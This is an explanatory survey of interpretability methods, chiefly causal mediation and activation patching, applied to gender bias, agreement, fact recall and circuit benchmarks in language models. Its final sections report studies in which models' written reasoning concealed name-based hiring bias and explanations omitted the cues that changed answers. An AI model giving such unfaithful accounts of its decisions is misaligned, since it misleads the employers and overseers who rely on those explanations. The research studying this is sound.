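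On the Professions prompts, about 4% of the neurons were enough to match the effect of all of them. More than half of these were in the first hidden layer or the embedding layer, which holds the numbers the network looks up for each word before any processing. This concentration is partly a result of the experiment's design. The edit enters the network through the embedding of the occupation word, so replacing all the embedding neurons for that word is the same as making the edit.

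The effect through 4% of the neurons can match the effect through all of them even if the other 96% are active. Many neurons and heads reduce the effect, so the contributions of the remaining components can cancel, for example if half raise the ratio and half lower it.

### Do the neurons work together?

The individual effects of the neurons in GPT-2 small add up to 4.0, but replacing all of them at once has an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that the neurons amplify one another's effects.

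Much of this gap may come from measuring effects on a ratio. Suppose each of ten neurons multiplies the ratio by 1.5, regardless of the others. Each has an individual effect of 0.5, and these add up to 5. Together, the neurons multiply the ratio by 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 57.7, an effect of 56.7, even though they don't interact.

This is how a language model would behave if its neurons worked independently. GPT-2 computes a score for every next word and converts the scores to probabilities with an exponential function, so a neuron that adds a fixed amount to the score for "he" multiplies the ratio by a fixed factor. On a prompt where many tiny effects add up to 4.0, multiplication alone could produce a joint effect of e⁴ − 1 ≈ 54, and more on prompts with a larger sum.

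For attention heads, the sum of the individual effects differed from the joint effect by only 0.7% to 11.3% across the GPT-2 models. The researchers take this as a sign that heads work mostly independently. But small effects nearly add up even when they multiply. For example, two heads that raise the ratio by 10% and 12% would together raise it by 23.2%, close to the sum of 22%. The Winobias effects in the smaller models are in this range, whereas the Professions effects are hundreds of times larger.

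The direct and indirect effects also nearly added up to the total effect. The formulas in the previous section imply that this requires the edit and the mediator not to interact, which here means that giving a head the attention weights from the edited prompt must change the ratio by the same amount whether the prompt says "she" or "he". Vig and colleagues compared these two changes for every head and prompt in Winobias. A straight line fitted to the results explained 78% of the variation and had a slope of 1.04, compared with 1 for exact agreement. For all but the smallest model, the indirect effect through all heads was larger than the direct effect.

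### Does the total effect measure bias?

A model with no stereotype about nurses would give "he" and "she" equal probabilities after "The nurse said that", so the ratio of the two probabilities would be 1. It should still predict "he" after "The man said that", because that is correct English. Vig and colleagues report that "he" was on average 21.9 times as likely as "she" after "man" in their templates. The unbiased model would therefore have a total effect of 21.9 / 1 − 1, or about 21.

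The total effect combines two properties of a model, its stereotype about the occupation and its use of gendered nouns:

TE + 1 = (preference for "he" after "man") × (preference for "she" after "nurse")

In the GPT-2 example, the preference for "she" after "nurse" is about 7 to 1 and the preference for "he" after "man" is about 13 to 1. Most of the total effect would disappear if the model stopped distinguishing men from women, even if its stereotype about nurses stayed the same. Here is how GPT-2 compares with two invented models:

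| Model | Ratio after "nurse" | Ratio after "man" | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 13.1 | 92.6 |
| No stereotype, good grammar | 1 | 21.9 | 20.9 |
| Strong stereotype, weak grammar | 0.25 | 4 | 15 |

The model with a strong stereotype has a smaller total effect than the model with no stereotype. Ranking the two models by the ratio after "nurse" would have put them in the correct order without any edit.

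The same problem affects the search for neurons. A neuron that only encodes that "man" goes with "he" will have a large indirect effect when the researcher copies its value into the nurse prompt, even if it plays no part in the stereotype. The pronoun prompts are better in this respect because, if a model has no gender associations, changing "she" to "he" should not affect whether "was caring" is more likely than "was screaming", and the total effect should be zero.

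#### Small denominators

Dividing by the original ratio gives great weight to prompts where that ratio is tiny. Suppose an edit raises the ratio to 10 on three prompts that start at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01. The effects are 19, 49 and 999, and their average is 356. If the last prompt had started at 0.02 instead of 0.01, its effect would be 499 and the average would fall by almost half, to 189.

This may also explain a confusing result about the two kinds of occupation. Vig and colleagues report an average effect in GPT-2 small of 129.4 for female-stereotyped occupations and 15.2 for male-stereotyped ones, and suggest that stereotypes about women's occupations are stronger. But the labels are probably swapped, because the overall average of 112.3 requires about 85% of the occupations to be in the group with the larger effect, and most of the occupations in their list are male-stereotyped. Edits such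 as "doctor" to "woman" would then have the larger effects, perhaps because "she" is very unlikely after many male-stereotyped occupations.

#### Other measures

The researchers repeated their analysis with three other measures. Each first rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to 1:

- The normalised difference subtracts one probability from the other and records how much the result changes.
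- The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in the two probabilities.
- The relative ℓ∞ distance is the logarithm of the larger of the two proportional changes.

The table applies their definitions to the nurse example, and to a version changed only so that "he" and "she" are equally likely after "nurse".

| Measure | GPT-2 | Without the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Relative change in the ratio | 92.6 | 12.1 |
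| Normalised difference | 1.61 | 0.86 |
| Total variation distance | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Relative ℓ∞ distance | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The normalised difference and the total variation distance have fixed upper limits, so a single prompt cannot dominate the average. The logarithm greatly reduces the influence of extreme ratios. But none of these measures falls to zero when the stereotype is gone, because they all still include the correct change from "nurse" to "man".

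Vig and colleagues report that the main patterns, including larger effects in larger models, held under every measure, though the effects were less concentrated in absolute terms. At least one set of published figures seems to contain an error. By definition, the total variation distance should be half the normalised difference on the filtered prompts, but the averages for DistilGPT-2 on Winobias are 0.358 and 0.045.

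### Prompts with "they"

The main experiments treat gender as binary, which Vig and colleagues acknowledge is a shortcoming of their datasets. In an additional test, they replaced the occupation with "person" and measured the probability of "they". The total effects were between 7.5 and 12.5 for the four smaller GPT-2 models and varied much less across prompts than the effects for "he" and "she".

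In DistilGPT-2, the probability of "they" after "The ___ said that" was between 0.2% and 4.2% for every occupation, while the probability of "he" ranged from 1.1% to 31.8%. Some of the probability of "they" probably comes from its plural use, as when an accountant says that they, meaning other people, must pay taxes. In GPT-2 medium, the effect was spread evenly over the layers. The researchers conclude that the models had not learned to use "they" for one person, at least in these templates.

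In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) designed prompts that distinguish following a stereotype from using the correct pronoun. For example, a text refers to a technician as "they", then to a customer as "she", and then requires a pronoun for the technician. The correct answer is "they", while a model following the stereotype would answer "he" and a model repeating the latest pronoun would answer "she".

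The researchers studied instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 families. For each of three possible influences on the answer, they searched for a part of the representation that would change the pronoun as predicted when they copied it from another text. In six models, copying the best part for the stereotype changed the pronoun as predicted in 60% to 90% of cases, and copying the best part for the pronoun stated in the text did so in 62% to 100%. All three influences combined accounted for at least 91% of the models' answers.

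The part that carried the latest pronoun was clearly separate, but the parts for the stereotype and the stated pronoun overlapped. An intervention that weakens the stereotype might therefore also make a model worse at using the stated pronoun.

### Weaker agreement in masked models

Vig and colleagues also tested two other models that predict the next word, Transformer-XL and XLNet. On Winobias, a few attention heads again accounted for most of the effect, and the direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total. Unlike in GPT-2, the neuron effects did not drop sharply after the embedding layer, and in Transformer-XL they grew over the first third of the layers.

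Agreement was weaker for BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, which fill in hidden words. These masked models have no single natural way to score a continuation of several words, such as "was caring", so the researchers tried six. The methods differed in whether they hid the following word and whether they added the special markers used in training. In the large version of BERT, a few heads stood out under one scoring method but not under another, and the total effect on Winobias ranged from 0.30 to 0.95.

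Larger versions of a model usually had larger effects on Winobias, but not on the Professions prompts, where the effect fell from 3.7 in the base version of BERT to 1.8 in the large one, and from 29.6 to 1.8 in RoBERTa.

### Where later studies located the effect

Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small and on versions of it with further training. The strongest neurons were again in the embedding layer and the first hidden layer. The layers with the strongest heads varied between versions.

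In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) used an expanded set of Professions prompts to look for attention heads responsible for gender bias in GPT-2 small. They replaced the heads' outputs at the last word of the prompt and used three search methods, which agreed on five of their top ten heads. Most of the heads were in the last four layers. They suggest that their results differ from Vig and colleagues' because of the prompts.

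Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, studied GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They added random noise to the words' representations, then restored the original values of some components to see which brought back the gap between "he" and "she". The early feed-forward layers (which process each word's representation separately) at the occupation word and the late attention layers at the last word had the strongest effects. This suggests that the early layers attach gender to the occupation, and attention later carries it to the position where the model predicts the pronoun.

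In *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, Yu and Ananiadou (2025) disabled heads one at a time in Llama-7B and measured how much the gender gap shrank. They also ranked heads by how much each directly raised the probability of the predicted word. Only four heads were in the top 20 on both measures.

| Study | Model | Most influential heads |
|---|---|---|
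| Vig and colleagues | GPT-2 small, Winobias | Layers 4 and 5 of 0–11 |
| Jeoung and Diesner | GPT-2 small, Winobias | Layer 0 |
| Chintam and colleagues | GPT-2 small, Professions | Mostly the last four layers |
| Cai and colleagues | GPT-2 XL and GPT-J | Late layers |
| Yu and Ananiadou | Llama-7B, disabling heads | Spread over all layers |

The finding about early processing of the occupation word has held up fairly well in GPT-2 and GPT-J, but the finding about middle-layer heads has not, even in the model where it was first observed. The studies used different prompts and interventions, so there may be no fixed set of "gender bias heads".

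### Tests on newer models

In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) reused the original datasets and ratio measure, and added the models Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B. They developed a faster way to search for groups of components with a large joint effect.

In Qwen3-1.7B, a few heads again had most of the effect. On Winobias, the best group they found with 10% of the heads had an effect of 0.090, and the best with 40% had 0.097. In Llama-3.2-1B, the effect grew from 0.75 with 10% of the heads to 2.75 with 40%, so it was not confined to a few heads. Larger models generally had larger effects, as in 2020, but Llama-3.2-1B had much larger effects on these pronoun prompts than the bigger Qwen model.

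Yan and colleagues also found pairs of heads whose joint effect differed from the sum of their separate effects. This qualifies the earlier conclusion that heads work independently, although differences in opposite directions can cancel out when many heads change together.

In GPT-2 small, a group of at most 15% of the neurons had an effect of 8,654 on the Professions prompts, compared with 112 for all neurons. In every model tested, about half of the components lowered the ratio when the researchers replaced them, so a search that leaves these out can push the ratio far above what the word "man" produces. Replacing only the selected neurons puts the network into a state that no edited prompt would cause, so the larger effect doesn't mean that they contain 77 times the model's bias.

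Other recent studies report that a minority of attention heads matters most, but their methods and numbers differ. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) cites earlier work in which 15% to 30% of heads drove the detection of stereotypes in BERT, RoBERTa and two versions of T5. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) describes clusters of heads in Qwen2.5-7B and two larger Qwen models that attend more to stereotypical words than to anti-stereotypical ones. Prompting the models to reason step by step balanced the attention overall but did not consistently suppress these heads. Like a successful probe, this attention pattern does not show that a head affects the answer.

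### Using the results to reduce bias

If a few components carry a bias, changing only those might remove it without harming the rest of the model. Chintam and colleagues took ten heads located as carrying gender bias in GPT-2 small and trained them on text with equal numbers of male and female pronouns. This improved the score on CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether a model prefers stereotypical sentences, by 3.5% to 4.8%, while training ten random heads did not help. On WinoBias, training the located heads improved the score by only about 1%, less than training random heads did. Training ten heads, located or random, worsened general word prediction by about 17%, compared with 44% for training the whole model.

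Cai and colleagues changed weights in the early feed-forward layers so that occupation words would lead to equal probabilities for "he" and "she". They measured bias as the absolute difference between the two probabilities, which is zero for a model with no preference. They report that this difference fell by an average of 71.4% over five models, but the fifteen results in their table average about 59%. Accuracy on seven tests of other abilities hardly changed.

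On the Professions prompts, changing early layers reduced the gap in GPT-J the most, from 23.4 percentage points to 7.5. Changing middle layers reduced it to 12.8, and changing late layers only to 23.1. This supports the finding that gender information arises early at the occupation word.

Jeoung and Diesner found that whether a method appears to reduce gender bias depends on the test. Training GPT-2 on text with the genders swapped reduced its preference for stereotypical sentences on CrowS-Pairs from 56.9% to 55.0%, where 50% is neutral. But on one test of associations between gender and topics such as science and the arts, measured bias rose from almost zero to 0.93.

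They also measured the total effect in versions of GPT-2 trained to classify comments as toxic. The effect fell by more than 95%, which they interpret as lower sensitivity to gender bias. The models may instead have become worse at predicting "he" after "man", since training a classifier does nothing to preserve next-word predictions. The ratio after the unedited occupation would help distinguish these explanations.

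A component can also affect gender bias because almost everything the model does depends on it. Yu and Ananiadou identified two neurons in an early layer of Llama-7B that contributed to gendered predictions. Disabling both reduced the model's accuracy from 51.9% to 7.5% in arithmetic and from 63.5% to 31.5% in reading comprehension. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies mediation analysis to models that process images and text, warns against removing layers just because they have large effects. Testing a component's effect on unrelated tasks before changing it would reveal such cases.

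## How are paired inputs used to locate a computation inside a model?

To measure indirect effects, Vig and colleagues ran GPT-2 on one text while giving a neuron or attention head the value it had on another. This operation is activation patching, and researchers now use it routinely to search whole models for the parts that perform a computation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the steps:

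1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and store its internal values.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's values with the stored ones.
4. Record how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat for every component of interest.

They advise starting with large parts of the model, such as the whole representation of a word at one layer, then moving to single heads and neurons. A variant called path patching passes the new value to only one later component, which shows whether two components are directly connected.

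To measure the movement, Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logits, the scores a language model gives to possible next words before it converts them to probabilities. Adding 2 to a word's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. *Test, then Route* (2026) uses the difference between two logits to compute a recovery score:

R = (patched difference − original difference) / (other prompt's difference − original difference)

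Suppose the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome" is −4 on the Colosseum prompt and 6 on the Louvre prompt. A patch that moves the difference from −4 to 1 has a recovery of 5/10 = 0.5. But a patch that merely damages the model, so that both cities get the same logit, moves the difference to 0 and has a recovery of 0.4. *Test, then Route* therefore counts an answer as changed only if the two candidate answers together keep at least 30% of the probability.

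### Inserting values in either direction

Suppose a classifier gives a review a high score with "lovely" and a low one with "horrible", and two attention heads carry the opinion. The classifier may need praise from both heads to give a high score, or praise from either one may be enough. Patching one head has these results:

| Patch | Both heads needed | Either head enough |
|---|---|---|
| Value from "horrible" inserted into the run on "lovely" | Score falls | Score stays high |
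| Value from "lovely" inserted into the run on "horrible" | Score stays low | Score rises |

Noising inserts the "horrible" value to test whether the high score depends on the head. Denoising inserts the "lovely" value to test whether the head is enough to restore the high score while the rest of the network still processes "horrible". With either test alone, a researcher would miss both heads in one of the two classifiers.

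Whether a head is called necessary or sufficient depends on which output the researcher wants to explain. If noising lowers the score, the head was necessary for the high score, and its new value was sufficient to produce the edit's effect. The natural indirect effect measures this change in score.

Denoising also shows little about where a component got its information. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. If the other prompt consists of random words, noising finds both the head and the neuron, but denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's stored value already includes the information the head copied.

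### The edit determines what patching can find

Patching can find a component only if its value differs between the two runs. Suppose a classifier has three neurons that respond to the adjective in "We had a lovely room facing the harbour", and all three influence the score. These are their values when the adjective changes:

| Word | Praise (+1) or criticism (−1) | Any opinion | Any adjective | Neurons that patching can find |
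|---|---|---|---|---|
| "lovely" (original) | +1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| "horrible" | −1 | 1 | 1 | Praise or criticism |
| "wooden" | 0 | 0 | 1 | Praise or criticism, any opinion |
| Random noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | All three |

Changing "lovely" to "horrible" isolates the computation that distinguishes praise from criticism. A researcher who tried only that edit might conclude that the neuron for opinions doesn't affect the score. Adding random noise reveals all three neurons but doesn't separate the processing of opinions from that of grammar. The amount of noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 experiment in which a model could still give the correct answer when the noise was slightly weaker than in the original work.

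### Verbs that agree with their subjects

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, applied Vig and colleagues' method to grammar. They switched the subject of a sentence between singular and plural, for example from "athlete" to "athletes", and compared the probabilities of "confuses" and "confuse". They used 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures.

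When the subject stood next to the verb, GPT-2's total effects were between 1,000 and 5,000, compared with less than 250 for gender bias. The formula exaggerates these effects because it multiplies two preferences. A model that favours the correct verb by 40 to 1 after both singular and plural subjects has a total effect of 40 × 40 − 1 = 1,599. The measure suits this task better than it suited gender bias, because changing the subject from singular to plural should completely reverse the model's preference.

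Adverbs between the subject and the verb increased the effect, while phrases containing another noun, such as "behind the cars" in "The mother behind the cars approves", reduced it. The neurons' indirect effects indicated that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL have two mechanisms for agreement, one of which is active only when the subject and verb are adjacent. XLNet uses one mechanism for all the structures. The attention heads showed no consistent pattern. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) later found that models trained to predict the next word share agreement neurons across languages.

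### Where does a model keep a fact?

In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a form of patching called causal tracing to study how GPT models recall facts. They added random noise to the prompt's initial representations, then restored the original values in one part of the model at a time to see which brought back the correct answer. The results pointed to feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, at the subject of the sentence, and many researchers came to think that facts are stored there.

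A year later, Hase and colleagues found that these locations were often not the best places to edit the model's weights to change a fact, so tracing was a poor guide to where to edit.

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) gave two models prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and looked for the layers that had to process the name for the model to answer "German". To test whether the model could do without some layers, they passed Merkel's representation straight to a later layer and filled the skipped layers with values from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers. They called the remaining layers a path, and searched for a longer alternative path for each fact.

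| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average path length, including the initial representation | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average last layer, main path | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average last layer, alternative path | 13.9 | 18.1 |

Most facts therefore need several layers. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds when it changes a step the fact has to pass through, whether or not the model stores the fact there. They did not edit the models to test this. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes the related point that activation patching shows where information takes effect during a run, which may not be where it came from. Its method looks for the source by swapping weights between two versions of a model.

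### Backup components

Some components become active only when others fail. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a model completing "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". If a researcher disables a head that supplies "Mary", a backup head supplies the name instead. As with redundant words in a review, testing one component at a time makes each look less important than it is.

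The backup is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 study in which other components made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, if a head adds 2 to the logit for "Mary", disabling it would lower the logit by only 0.6, so the test would detect the head's effect but understate it. Denoising helps when several components can each produce the answer, because restoring any one of them brings the answer back.

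The alternative paths for facts may be backups of this kind. Hochman and colleagues found them only by intervening, and do not know whether the models ever use them in normal operation.

### States that never occur naturally

Patching can put a model into a state that no text would produce. The risk is greatest when researchers overwrite a component with zeros, which *reward-lens* (2026) describes as outside the model's normal range by construction. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) prefer values from a real second text because the component takes those values in normal use.

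Each patched value is realistic on its own, but its combination with the other values may not be. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a stored value may not fit its new context. It recommends checking that removing the component destroys the behaviour, that the result holds for new prompts, and that patching unrelated states has no effect.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes representations as combinations of words and roles, such as "subject" or "object". The researchers used this description to calculate how a representation should change from one simple sentence to another. They then inserted the calculated values in place of the stored values that ordinary patching uses, and the effects were nearly identical. Patching therefore seems to work on such sentences because the model encodes words and roles in a regular way.

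Hochman and colleagues repeated their search without the values from Bill Gates, filling the skipped layers with Merkel's latest representation instead. The average path length hardly changed, but the alternative paths in Llama ended at layer 17.7 on average instead of 13.9. The number of steps was therefore a more reliable finding than their location.

### Neurons, heads, directions or subspaces?

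Researchers must also choose which units to patch. Neurons and attention heads come from the model's design, so an individual neuron or head doesn't have to match a concept. A concept may instead correspond to a direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons, or to a subspace made up of several directions.

For example, suppose two neurons encode both the opinion of a room and its price:

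neuron 1 = opinion + price

neuron 2 = opinion − price

Opinion is +1 for "lovely" and −1 for "horrible", and price is +1 for "cheap" and −1 for "expensive". A researcher runs the model on a review of a lovely, cheap room and inserts values from a review of a horrible, expensive one:

| What the researcher replaces | Neurons 1 and 2 | Opinion | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2, 0 | +1 | +1 |
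| Neuron 1 | −2, 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2 | 2, 0 | +1 | +1 |
| The direction for opinion | 0, −2 | −1 | +1 |

Replacing neuron 1 changes both opinion and price, and replacing neuron 2 changes neither. In this example, only the direction that averages the two neurons separates the two concepts.

Mueller and colleagues compared such units in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). One of its tests asks whether a model carries a digit when it adds. The sum 17 + 25 requires carrying a one, but 30 + 47 does not. If a researcher has found the unit that represents the carried digit, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. These are the percentages of such predictions that came true for Llama 3.1, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

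| Unit | Position of the correct answer in a science quiz | Country of a city | Carried digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned directions | 74 (84) | 58 (64) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 69 (82) | 53 (59) | 47 (58) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 55 (67) | 50 (57) | 38 (55) |
| Whole representation | 47 (72) | 47 (53) | 35 (45) |

The learned directions come from distributed alignment search, which adjusts them until patching them has the predicted effect. Its lead is unsurprising because it was the only method that used the target concept to construct its units. Sparse autoencoders, which are designed to find meaningful features, did no better than plain neurons. The low scores for the carried digit may mean that the models add in some other way.

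In a 2025 competition based on the benchmark, one team raised the average for countries from 58% to 70% by adding non-linear functions to the training of the directions. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), who report this result in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, warn that a flexible enough method can find almost any variable, even one the model does not have. Probes have the same weakness when they learn a task themselves.

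### Which search methods work best?

The benchmark's other track tests circuits, which are sets of components and connections that together perform a task. Mueller and colleagues replace everything outside a circuit with values from a second text and calculate how much of the full model's preference for the correct answer remains, where 1 means all of it. They repeat this for circuits of many sizes and compute two scores. The distance score measures how far the results are from 1, so 0 is best. The performance score is higher when the circuits favour the correct answer more strongly, and it can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that favour the wrong answer.

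The tasks are completing sentences like the one about John and Mary, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. These are results for the sentences with names:

| Method | Distance, GPT-2 | Distance, Qwen-2.5 | Performance, GPT-2 | Performance, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | – | – |
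| Patching every connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 2.30 | 1.21 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| Attribution patching in several steps | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Combination of methods (competition) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Filtered connections (competition) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |

Patching every connection takes at least one run per connection, which is too slow for large models. Attribution patching uses the gradient to estimate all the effects from a few runs, and repeating the calculation in several small steps makes the estimates more accurate. The approximation did better than exact patching on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this was partly because they could run exact patching on fewer examples and partly because effects measured one connection at a time do not predict what happens when many change together.

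The competition's two strongest entries improved on these methods. One averaged the scores from four methods, and the other discarded connections that helped on some samples and hurt on others. The second entry usually had very good distance scores, but it did worse than simple attribution patching on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1 (0.45 compared with 0.09). Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner.

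Success on these short tasks may not carry over to longer answers. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) applied patching to two newer models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers identified two groups of tokens (words or parts of words) that seemed to contribute most to the effect of a prompt change. Patching both groups recovered only 16.2% of the effect in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek, so most of the effect must depend on other positions or other parts of the models.

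### What would the changed model have written?

After locating a computation, researchers may change it permanently, and they then need to know what else the change does to the model's writing. Comparing one text from before the change with one from after is not enough, because a language model picks its words partly at random and the texts would differ anyway.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, by Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, solves this by reusing the random draws. A model can choose a word by adding a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each word's logit and taking the word with the highest total. This gives every word exactly its usual probability. Suppose someone edits a model so that it places the Louvre in Rome:

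| | Paris | Rome | Word chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit before the edit | 3.0 | 1.0 | |
| Random number | 0.2 | 0.9 | |
| Total before the edit | 3.2 | 1.9 | Paris |
| Logit after the edit | 2.0 | 2.5 | |
| Total after the edit, same random numbers | 2.2 | 3.4 | Rome |

If the random numbers had been 1.8 for Paris and 0.3 for Rome, the model would have chosen Paris both before and after the edit.

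The method also works for a text whose random numbers nobody recorded. At each position, it draws a total (logit plus random number) for the word that appears in the text, then a lower total for every other word. Subtracting each word's logit from its total gives random numbers that would have produced the same text, and the changed model then generates its own text with those numbers.

Ravfogel and colleagues made this edit to GPT-2 XL with MEMIT, a technique that changes a fact by adjusting a few weights. They tested it on 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris. In the edited model's versions, the location changed to Rome in 54.6% of cases and stayed Paris in the rest. Other details changed too. In one sentence, the museum's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, and the founding date from 1308 to 1108.

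The researchers also had the models continue 500 Wikipedia openings unrelated to the edits. MEMIT changed about 10% to 15% of the text, less than the other interventions, which included steering the representations and training the model to follow instructions. After an edit that placed koalas in New Zealand instead of Australia, GPT-2 XL placed a moth in Switzerland and Italy instead of Mexico and Central America.

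The share of changed text can exaggerate the number of separate side effects, because one different word influences every word after it. The pairs also depend on an assumption about how the model draws its words. Another sampling procedure could leave each word's probability unchanged but pair the original text with a different counterfactual. Ravfogel and colleagues chose the Gumbel procedure partly because it replaces a word only if the intervention raised the new word's probability by a larger factor than the original word's.

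## What do input edits show about today's language models?

Today's language models write free text and choose their words partly at random, so an edit changes how often a behaviour occurs. To measure the change, a researcher has to collect many responses to each version of the prompt.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Google's open model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short animation script. The script's function randomNum(max, min) picks a random whole number from 0 up to but not including "max", then adds "min". With the values 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in 1 of 30. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the error, and neutral names suppressed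 it.

### How many responses are enough?

Thirty responses per version are plenty for a fall from 87% to 3%, but not for a small effect. Suppose a behaviour really occurs in 50% of responses to the original prompt and 60% of responses to the edited one. With n responses to each version, the standard error of the measured difference is:

√(0.5 × 0.5/n + 0.6 × 0.4/n) = 0.7/√n

For n = 30, this is 0.13, which is larger than the difference of 0.10. In about a fifth of such experiments, the edited prompt would show the lower rate. By the usual convention, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors:

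| Responses per version | Standard error | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.13 | 12% |
| 100 | 0.07 | 30% |
| 200 | 0.05 | 52% |
| 400 | 0.035 | 82% |

Detecting the difference 80% of the time takes about 385 responses per version, and detecting a difference half as large would take about four times as many.

Karvonen and colleagues avoid the problem by looking only for large effects. They count an edit as effective if it moves the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as ineffective if it moves the rate by at most 15. They leave out edits that fall in between. A strict threshold is useful because their system tries 5 to 15 edits for each behaviour. At the usual significance level, testing 15 edits that have no effect would give at least one false positive 54% of the time.

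An auditor who wants to know how a model treats people in general needs many job applications more than many responses about each one. Four hundred responses about one application measure an edit's effect for that applicant, but they don't show whether the effect holds for others. Collecting one response about each of 400 applications measures the average effect across applicants.

### Swapping names in realistic job applications

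Researchers now run audit studies on language models by swapping job applicants' names and asking the models which applicants to interview. As before, the results measure the effect of a signal of race or gender, such as a name, rather than the effect of race or gender as a whole.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks found that the result depends on the rest of the prompt. They tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. An instruction to avoid discrimination seemed to remove bias in simple prompts, but it stopped working when they added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and culture and a requirement to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points. Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white applicants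 and women over men.

The selective requirement may have exposed an existing preference. Suppose a name adds 0.3 to the logit for "interview". If the model already invites 98% of applicants, the rate rises only to 98.5%, but if it invites 50%, the rate rises to 57%. An audit in which nearly everyone gets an interview could therefore miss a preference that matters much more to an employer with few places. The company descriptions may also have had their own effect, for example by mentioning diversity. Separating the two explanations would require adding each detail alone.

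The models also responded to subtler signals of race, such as an applicant's college, so deleting names would not stop race from affecting the decisions. Their written reasoning gave no sign of the bias, although employers might rely on that reasoning to check a decision.

### Does the explanation name what moved the answer?

Input edits can test a model's explanation of its own answer. If changing a concept in the input changes the answer, a good explanation of the original answer should mention that concept. An explanation can also fail by citing a concept that doesn't affect the answer.

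Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as arranging the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct answer was always "(A)". The accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 fell by as much as 36 percentage points, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the cues. Such cues have become less useful for testing because newer models follow them less often.

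In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton and colleagues used a language model to change one ordinary concept at a time in a question, then compared each concept's effect on the answer with how often the explanations cited it. Some explanations hid the influence of social stereotypes, and some answers to medical questions cited evidence that had not been decisive.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object to changing one concept at a time because this can miss concepts that matter only in combination, as with the earlier classifier that needed both "lovely" and "recommend". Single edits can also produce implausible cases. When Mayne and colleagues applied Matton and colleagues' method to records of breast cancer patients, some edited records were medically inconsistent.

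They therefore used pairs of real records that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. A second model, the predictor, received the first model's answer about one record and had to predict its answer about the other. It did this once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

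gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

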